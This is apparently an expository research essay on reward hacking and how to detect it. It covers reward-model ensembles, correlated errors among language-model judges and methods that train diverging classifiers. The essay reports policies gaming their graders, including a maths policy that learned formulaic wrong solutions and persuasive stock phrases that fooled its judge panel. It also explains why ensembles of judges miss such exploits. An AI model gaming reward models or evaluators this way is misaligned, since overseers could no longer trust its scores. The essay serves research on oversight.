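The figures for hidden branches are for a 90% chance of success, while those for the grids are for identifying the path with certainty. For the grids, the third column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of paths. With 3,432 hidden branches, the auditor would need 3,088 queries instead of 14. Grids take fewer queries because half the shortest paths go right from the first square and half go down, so one answer eliminates half the candidates.

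Shihab and colleagues also moved the hidden branches into a more familiar layout, a corridor leading to side rooms, with one policy behaving oddly in each room. The audit again took 14 queries for 16 rooms and 115 for 128. All these query counts come from the mathematics, so they confirm when an audit would be hard but don't show how often differences between trained policies are hidden this way.

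The delivery robot is closer to the grid than to the hidden branches, because the designers can learn which corridor it will take by asking one question at the mail room door. It would be closer to the hidden branches if it broke a vase on only one floor of a thousand-storey building. The designers would then have to check most of the floors, unless they had reason to suspect a particular one.

Designers can also make the audit easier by shrinking the set of near-optimal policies. If they already trust one optimal policy, they can lower each new policy's score by λ times its occupancy distance from the trusted one. Shihab and colleagues tried this on the 252 shortest paths of the 6 × 6 grid, with a tolerance of 0.01. Setting λ to 0.02 left 16 paths in the near-optimal set, and setting it to 0.1 left only the trusted path. If the trusted path is flawed, every remaining policy will be close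 to a flawed one.

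## Do reward models disagree about a policy that exploits them?

Designers can also score one policy's behaviour with several reward models and check whether the scores disagree. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to serve as the proxy reward. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

To supply the training data, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The network gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, and the training program adjusts the network until

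1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂))

predicts as well as possible how often people prefer the second response. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The policy then trains to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so one reward model can score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than another without any real disagreement. Researchers have to put the models on a common scale before comparing them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten identically trained reward models also differed substantially in the gap between their scores for the preferred and rejected responses, which a constant offset cannot explain.

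Suppose the designers of the delivery robot film some of its runs, ask people to compare them, and train five reward models on the answers. In every filmed run, the sensor's light comes on exactly when a parcel arrives. Four models learn to reward the sight of a parcel and the fifth learns to reward the light, so all five predict people's choices equally well. If the robot later trips the sensor without a parcel, only the fifth model gives it a high score, and this disagreement reveals the exploit. But if all five models had learned to reward the light, they would agree and the designers would see nothing wrong.

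### Twenty-five models with almost the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested which of these happens in practice. A reward model usually learns language from a large body of text (pretraining), then learns to judge responses (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy on held-out data.

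| Parameters | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful answers | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The models began to disagree when the researchers used them to choose responses. In best-of-16 sampling, a policy writes 16 responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. For Reddit summaries and helpful answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, at every size. Some of these differences are probably harmless, since several of the 16 responses may be about equally good.

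When one reward model selected a response as the best, the other reward models gave that response a lower score than the selecting model did, and those with a different pretraining seed scored it lowest. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining seed scored it too high, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. Larger models did not close this gap.

Reward models also disagreed more as RLHF went on, especially when the penalty for leaving the policy's original behaviour was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this every 2,000 training steps by sampling five summaries of each post and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Pairs with different pretraining seeds agreed least. A policy that optimises one reward model thus tends to produce responses on which other reward models disagree, and the warning sign depends on this disagreement.

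Combining the reward models also helped. With 3-billion-parameter models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

The evaluator in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same human judgements as the reward models being tested, so it may have shared some of their faults. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those judgements. The ensembles still did better, but this evaluation revealed more reward hacking after RLHF. Auditors who train their evaluator on the same data as the reward models will therefore probably miss some of the reward hacking.

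### Flaws that every model rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted far from both the original policy and the human data. They found five that ensembles did not prevent, even with different pretraining seeds:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the helpful answers in the human data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble's average score, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Training on three of the five members separately had much the same result.
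- **Length.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the post also doubled.
- **Short factual summaries.** When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same summaries also left out more of the figures in the source, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. The human data contained few summaries as long as those the policy eventually wrote, so the reward models couldn't learn from it when to stop rewarding length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same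 wrong way.

A policy can exploit all the reward models even if they don't agree exactly. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence in a summary. Ten unnecessary sentences would then add between 8 and 12 points. The models disagree more about this summary than about a shorter one, but all five still reward the padding.

### More hopeful results

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got better results in an artificial setting. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of humans, so they could calculate the "true" reward of any response. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences, using a different fine-tuning seed for each model. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among people.

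They combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average score, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. If four models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it 5, the mean is 1, the lowest score is 0 and the variance is 4. With λ at 0.5, the third rule gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. If all five models score a response 5, however, every rule gives 5, even if the response is terrible.

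The researchers first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when some preferences were reversed. As the number of responses grew, the true reward never fell under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did under the mean when some preferences were reversed.

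The fall in true reward was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the policy's original behaviour. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The source of the errors may explain why Coste and colleagues were more successful than Eisenstein and colleagues. Coste and colleagues reversed preferences at random, so the errors did not favour any style of response. Human raters, however, can all make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of articles. The project's researchers blamed hurried raters, who had preferred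 copied sentences because copying was a quick way to judge accuracy. Reward models trained on those comparisons would probably all have learned to reward copying.

A penalty on disagreement can limit such a shared preference, but perhaps much too late. In the padding example, n unnecessary sentences add n points to the mean score and 0.02n² to the variance. With λ at 0.5, they change the combined score by n − 0.01n², which increases until the summary has 50 unnecessary sentences.

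### Does more disagreement mean more error?

Disagreement is most useful if it is largest where the reward models are most wrong. To test this, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all their human comparisons and treated its predictions as correct. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, using that model's labels, and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble's predictions were worst.

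Disagreement was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached only 0.36 with 42. Even with 42, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error, and using it to choose which comparisons to show people worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained network. The later experiments with different pretraining seeds support this explanation.

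Very strong disagreement may be more informative. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models that differ in their random seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and response quality, as measured by another artificial standard, was only −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on responses from a model trained to provoke disagreement. A response on which the reward models disagree sharply therefore deserves a closer look, but small differences in disagreement are little help in judging which responses are better.

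### Training new policies on an old reward

A policy trained alongside a reward model may never visit the situations where the reward is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. They judged all the policies by the true reward, which they knew because the tasks were simulated.

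For the half cheetah, the simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of feedback. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each. When the original policies trained longer between rounds, they did better, but the new policies did worse. The researchers suggest that the longer training filled the reward models' data with examples of good running, so the models learned too little about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with.

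An ensemble helped in a simpler environment, where the agent earns rewards for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward models had little data about the outer one and sometimes assigned it high rewards by accident. When the researchers trained new policies on a single reward model, some did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When they used the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

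The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so a designer who looked only at those policies would not have noticed the problem. Averaging worked because the accidental high rewards differed between models. It would not have removed a high reward that all five models had learned from the same misleading data.

### Which errors does disagreement measure?

Averaging reward models' scores brings the result closer to the true reward only if the models' errors cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the original policy's responses, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to calculate how quickly reward hacking falls as the ensemble grows. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study the errors that remain after averaging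 and show that disagreement among the models does not measure them.

Suppose J judges score a response. Each judge can be a reward model or a language model asked for a rating. Judge j's score is

r_j = q + e_j,

where q is the true quality of the response and e_j is the judge's error, which averages zero across the possible responses. (The full version also gives each judge a constant offset for each prompt.) The average score is q + ē, where ē is the average of the judges' errors.

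Let the disagreement, D, be the average squared difference between a judge's score and the average score. True quality is part of every score, so it cancels:

D = (1/J) Σ (e_j − ē)² = (1/J) Σ e_j² − ē².

If each judge's error has variance σ², then averaging over many responses gives

average D = σ² − Var(ē).

Disagreement and the variance of the average error therefore always add up to σ². How they divide it depends on ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of J errors contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

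Var(ē) = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

and subtracting this from σ² gives

average D = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table below shows the results for five judges with σ² = 1. The last column is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the average of these five.

| Correlation of errors | Average disagreement | Variance of the average error | Equivalent independent judges |
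|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Less disagreement here means more risk, because the policy optimises the average score and can exploit any error left in it. Adding judges reduces the variance of the average error, but not below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.65, the variance is 0.72σ² with five judges and about 0.65σ² with a thousand.

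Low disagreement can also mean that the judges are accurate. Five judges with independent errors of variance 0.25 have the same average disagreement, 0.2, as five judges whose errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.75. But the variance of the judges' average error is 0.05 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

No analysis of the scores alone can separate shared error from true quality. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount h to the quality of a response and subtracting h from every judge's error, which leaves every score unchanged. If all the judges score a long summary 2 points above a short one, the long summary may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and the judges may all give 2 extra points for length. Designers need outside evidence to tell which is true. Similarly, the limit on the gap between two tied policies cannot show how either compares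 with a good one.

Shared errors matter more as the search for high scores intensifies. Suppose a program generates K responses and picks the one with the highest average score. If the average error follows a normal distribution with variance v, the picked response's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2v ln K).

For five judges with σ² = 1, this limit is about 1.1 points with 16 responses if the judges' errors are independent, and 2.0 if the correlation between their errors is 0.65. With 256 responses, the limits rise to 1.5 and 2.8.

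The outside evidence must also be reliable. If researchers use a stronger judge's scores as the standard of true quality, random error in those scores will look like an error shared by all the other judges. A second standard can correct for this only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, two such standards from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers.

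### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for whether they came from the same company.

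These shared mistakes distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is

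(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Zero means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy were more similar by this measure, even when different developers had built them.

Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A panel can therefore be most lenient towards a policy that makes the same mistakes as its members.

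Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence such a panel provides. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

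independent judges.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Disagreement was still informative, because the panel's accuracy was 90.9% on unanimous verdicts and 63.1% on split ones. A designer could reasonably send the split verdicts to people for review, but would be wrong to assume that the unanimous ones are correct.

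Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, and changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference.

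Even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. This makes it less likely that the result is due only to ambiguous questions, where the judges' "errors" might be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. On a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does, the panel was worth 2.0 independent judges.

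Later results are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones on its main test, and 2.9 on a safety dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more evidence than a new prompt.

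A panel of correlated judges can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, but Kohli's best single judge roughly matched the full panel on one dataset and beat it on the others. Even when a correlated panel helps, its unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

### Penalising disagreement during training

Designers can lower a policy's reward for behaviour on which reward models disagree, as Coste and colleagues did. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the rules for combining scores as forms of pessimism, which assign a lower reward when the reward model is uncertain. It derives a single formula for this adjustment by replacing each score with a probability distribution over possible rewards.

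*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to rewards when disagreement is high, either among networks that estimate the value of each action or among simulated people who rate it. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds, and it also worked on simulated walking and hopping robots.

The method explicitly assumes that the reward's expected error is no larger than some increasing function of both kinds of disagreement. Shared errors undermine this assumption, because if every network and every rater overrates an action, disagreement is low but the error is large. The assumption could still hold if the function allowed for a large error at zero disagreement, but then low disagreement would not imply a small error. Singha's results therefore show that discounting works when errors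 and disagreement occur together, but designers cannot assume that they will with a new reward.

Penalising disagreement may also add little to a simple average. Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems. The other rules, which included using the lowest score and penalising disagreement, did so on 7.5% to 10.8%, and none differed significantly from the average. But the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test left little room for any rule to do well.

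### A panel gamed by its own student

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy against its judges for much longer. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, a judge estimated the probability that "Yes" was the right reply to "Is the answer correct?", and the policy's reward was the logarithm of that probability. At first, the model acted as its own judge.

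This at first raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that got high scores from the judge without solving the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again while the average reward increased. The policy had found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

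One strongly dissenting judge would have lowered the reward sharply, because the reward was an average of logarithms. If three judges put the probability of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. The continued rise in reward suggests that the judges were becoming more favourable overall, and that none consistently gave the wrong solutions a very low probability of being correct. A penalty on disagreement might have delayed the collapse, but the researchers did not test one.

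Outside evidence was far more effective. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge and showed it the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

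## Can disagreement be used to find the objective that was meant?

Designers learn more from outside evidence, such as the correct answers that Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge, when they collect it where candidate solutions disagree. For example, once the sensor has moved to the west wing, one human judgement is enough to choose between a delivery robot that takes parcels to the sensor and one that still takes them to the east end.

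This works only if the designers have both robots. Retraining with new random seeds might give them ten robots that all head east. Several methods therefore train models to fit the same labels but disagree on other inputs. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which are simpler to study than policies.

### Cows, camels and independent answers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier that learns from photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could label every training photo correctly by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. Their method, DivDis, trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head must fit the labelled photos. The heads must also give statistically independent answers on a second set of photos, which has no labels but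 includes some cows in the desert. For two heads, the training program minimises

label error of both heads + λ₁ × I + λ₂ × (error in each head's overall mix of answers),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. I is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled photos:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b. I is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photo the same label.

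Lee and colleagues chose independence over complete disagreement because two heads can disagree on every unlabelled photo and still rely on the same feature. This happens when one head always gives the opposite of the other's answer.

After training, a person labels the few photos on which the heads differ most, and the designers keep the head that gets the most of them right. Sixteen labels were enough to choose between two heads in most experiments. One label was enough in a test where each image showed a handwritten digit next to a car or truck. People can sometimes choose without new labels by checking which part of an image each head relies on. In that test, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

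The main results come from Waterbirds, a set of photos of land birds and water birds. In a modified version, every water bird in the training data appears on water and every land bird on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. Two ordinary models, trained separately and combined, scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. Using new labels to choose between two ordinary models gave only 36.0%, since labels can't help much when every candidate has learned the same shortcut.

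DivDis does not always outperform other methods. On a dataset of celebrity photos, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels showing which group each photo belonged to, but 40.6% when tuned without them.

### Training a second model to contradict the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models one after another. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second minimises

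label error + α × average of −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where α is a weight, the average runs over the unlabelled examples, and p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models answer differently. If both are 90% sure of the same answer, it is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If they are 90% sure of opposite answers, it is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

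Suppose the first model recognises a crowned crane by a feature that a porcupine also has. If the unlabelled photos include a porcupine, the second model has to use different features, such as the crane's beak and red throat pouch.

In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched its shape in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary model got 12.3% right, about as well as guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. D-BAT also raised accuracy in detecting tumours in images from a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1%, but it barely changed accuracy on pictures of household objects, from 50.4% to 51.1%.

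The choice of unlabelled data affects the result. In a test with digits next to vehicles, where guessing would score 50%, D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed vehicles, but 58.0% when they showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can agree with the first on familiar images and contradict it on the rest, without learning anything new about the task.

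### Disagreeing on only some of the cases

Most unlabelled data will include many ordinary cases, such as cows on grass, where the right candidates should agree. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, therefore push the heads apart only on the cases where they already differ most. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. With two heads and yes-or-no answers, it works as follows:

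1. The user sets r, the smallest share of the N unlabelled examples on which the two candidates are likely to conflict.
2. For each example, the program calculates p₁(0) p₂(1), the probability that the first head answers no and the second yes. It picks the k examples with the highest values, where k = rN/2.
3. It does the same for p₁(1) p₂(0), the opposite conflict.
4. It trains the heads to be more confident in these conflicting answers, while still fitting the labelled data. It then returns to step 2.

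The loss is

label error + (λ/k) Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)] + (λ/k) Σ [−log p₁(1) − log p₂(0)],

where λ is a weight, the first sum runs over the examples from step 2 and the second over those from step 3. The remaining examples add nothing, so the heads can agree on them at no cost. Training thus enlarges small differences that arose by chance. In practice, the program starts with r at zero and raises it gradually.

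### Why the assumed rate matters

Suppose people have labelled films of deliveries as successes or failures, always with the sensor at the east end. One head learns to check whether the parcel reached the sensor, and the other whether it reached the east end, which is the pair of checks the designers need. The designers also have 100 unlabelled films from buildings where the sensor may be elsewhere.

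The table shows the disagreement part of each loss for this ideal pair, using natural logarithms and weights of 1. The values assume that each head assigns 99% probability to every answer it gives, answers yes half the time, and is the one answering yes in half of the pair's disagreements.

| Films on which the heads should conflict | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, r = 10% | ACE, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
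| 10 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. With DivDis, the ideal pair gets the lowest loss when the heads should conflict on half the films. If they should conflict on only ten films, training can lower the loss by making one head give wrong answers on others. With D-BAT, the ideal pair gets the lowest loss only when the heads should conflict on every film.

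With ACE, the ideal pair does well as long as r is no higher than the true rate. If r is 50% and the true rate is 10%, the program picks 25 films for each direction of conflict, but only 5 belong there. It then trains the heads to disagree about the other 20 as well.

Daniels and colleagues prove these conditions for two heads in general. For DivDis, the best rate is 50% only if at least one head predicts yes half the time. But a low loss for the ideal pair does not guarantee that training will find it. The ideal pair also has the lowest possible loss under ordinary training, which still often produces two heads that rely on the same simple feature. Setting r too low causes a milder version of this problem, because the heads can achieve a low loss without separating fully.

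The experiments fit this account. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, with true rates from 10% to 100%. With r at 10%, ACE did best at a true rate of 10% and lost accuracy as the true rate rose. With r at 50%, it beat the other methods at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis got its best results at a true rate of 50%, and D-BAT at 100%. The researchers used the test labels to match heads to concepts, so the results show whether the heads learned the right concepts, but not whether a designer could have picked the right head.

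They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, in which some training photos do show birds on a mismatched background. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation for the last column.

| Method | Bird type | Background | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
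| ACE, r = 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, r = 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

On bird type, the difference between DivDis and the better version of ACE is small compared with the variation between runs. ACE's clear advantage is that its other head learned to recognise the background much more accurately, which matters to designers who don't yet know which candidate they want. With r at 10%, however, ACE did little better on the worst group than ordinary training did.

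Designers can search for a suitable r by training with many values and choosing the highest value that doesn't noticeably raise the held-out loss. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderate on real photos. But the search takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true rates.

Their other main concern is that heads can disagree over irrelevant features while still fitting the labels. One head might learn to check for the sensor and the other the lighting in the film. A person who labels a few films would reject the second head, but if neither head has learned the intended objective, labels will only identify the better of two wrong heads.

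### Go right, or get the coin?

An earlier version of ACE produced two candidate rewards for an agent in CoinRun, the video game in which agents had learned to run right and ignore the coin.

In *CoinRun*, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin.

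The researchers used the two rewards to train two agents. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the rewards. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the rewards scored highly, and chose the one that showed success. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels where the coins had been moved, using the reward that matched the chosen image.

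| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. A single human choice helped a lot, but the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of its improvement may have come from training on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never did.

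The algorithm was proprietary and the paper didn't explain how it worked, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues later published the loss described above, with a patent pending, but tested it on classifiers, not game-playing agents. It would be useful to know whether the published version can separate the two goals in CoinRun.

### Planning for every reward that fits

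The prudent agent tried to do well under both rewards without asking anyone which was right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already developed a more general form of this idea. They treat the proxy reward as evidence about what the designers want, and assume that the designers probably chose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a list of weights that might describe the intended objective, then

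P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and φ lists the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. β is larger for designers who are better at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer might have chosen, so that weights don't seem likely merely because they give everything a high score.

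Suppose the designers of the delivery robot tested it in a building without vases. The number of broken vases in φ is then zero whatever the penalty, so the proxy gives no evidence about whether the intended penalty is 0, 5 or 5,000. The robot then moves to a building where the middle corridor has a vase and takes 8 steps, while the north corridor is clear and takes 10. Going north scores 9.0 under all three penalties, and the middle route scores 9.2, 4.2 or −4,990.8. A robot that plans for the worst case goes north, and loses 0.2 points by doing so if the intended penalty is 0.

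Caution can reduce the score by much more. If the north corridor closes, this robot will leave the parcel in the mail room. That is the right choice if the penalty is 5,000, but it gives up 4.2 points if the penalty is 5 and 9.2 if it is 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps of grass and dirt. The designer's reward did not cover lava because the training map had none. On new maps that were 5% lava, a robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, but the cautious robot did so less often. In another version, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training but sometimes disagreed later, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. All the robots had more trouble avoiding lava when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

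The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the researchers' "giant pot of gold". The method is slow because it has to solve planning problems while working out which rewards are likely. It also needs the intended objective, or something close to it, to be among the rewards it considers.

The assumption about designers is another weakness. Suppose the training building did have a vase in its shortest corridor, and the designers forgot it. The proxy would lead the robot to break the vase in training, and the method would count this as evidence that the designers don't mind.

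*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent the possible rewards. The agent repeatedly draws N reward models from the ensemble and adjusts its policy to do better on the average of the k lowest rewards. A smaller k relative to N makes it more cautious.

In their first task, the agent sees handwritten digits and earns 1 point for each one it names correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25 points. After training, the researchers show it pictures of clothes. An agent that relied on one reward model asked for help less than 2% of the time.

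Suppose five reward models are given a picture of a boot and predict rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 for answering "seven". The average is 0.4, so an agent that maximised the average would answer "seven" rather than ask for help. With N = 5 and k = 2, an agent that averages only the two lowest predictions gets 0 and asks for help. If all five models predicted 0.9, it would answer "seven" at any setting.

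Mohammedalamen and colleagues report cautious behaviour in all their tasks, including a simple driving task that required planning several steps ahead. They never told the agent which actions were safe, but someone had to choose k and N. In the digit task, each unnecessary request for help loses the agent 0.75 of the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned.

### Looking for a situation that settles the question

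Designers can avoid much of this lost reward by finding out which candidate is right. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that proposes new environments in which the current reward might fail. The designer writes a reward that works in the proposed environment. The system then updates its estimate of the intended objective and proposes another environment.

It chooses the environment M with the highest expected information gain,

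H(w) − expected H(w | the designer's answer for M),

where H is the entropy of the system's beliefs about the weights. Suppose four vase penalties are equally likely: 0, 5, 50 and 5,000. The entropy is 2 bits. If the designer's answer reveals only how the robot should behave, three possible test buildings would give the following results.

| Test building | Penalties for which the robot should break the vase | Information gained |
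|---|---|---|
| No vase | Not applicable | 0 bits |
| Vase in the middle corridor, clear route two steps longer | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| Vase in the only corridor | 0 and 5 | 1 bit |

The last building is the most informative because it splits the candidates evenly.

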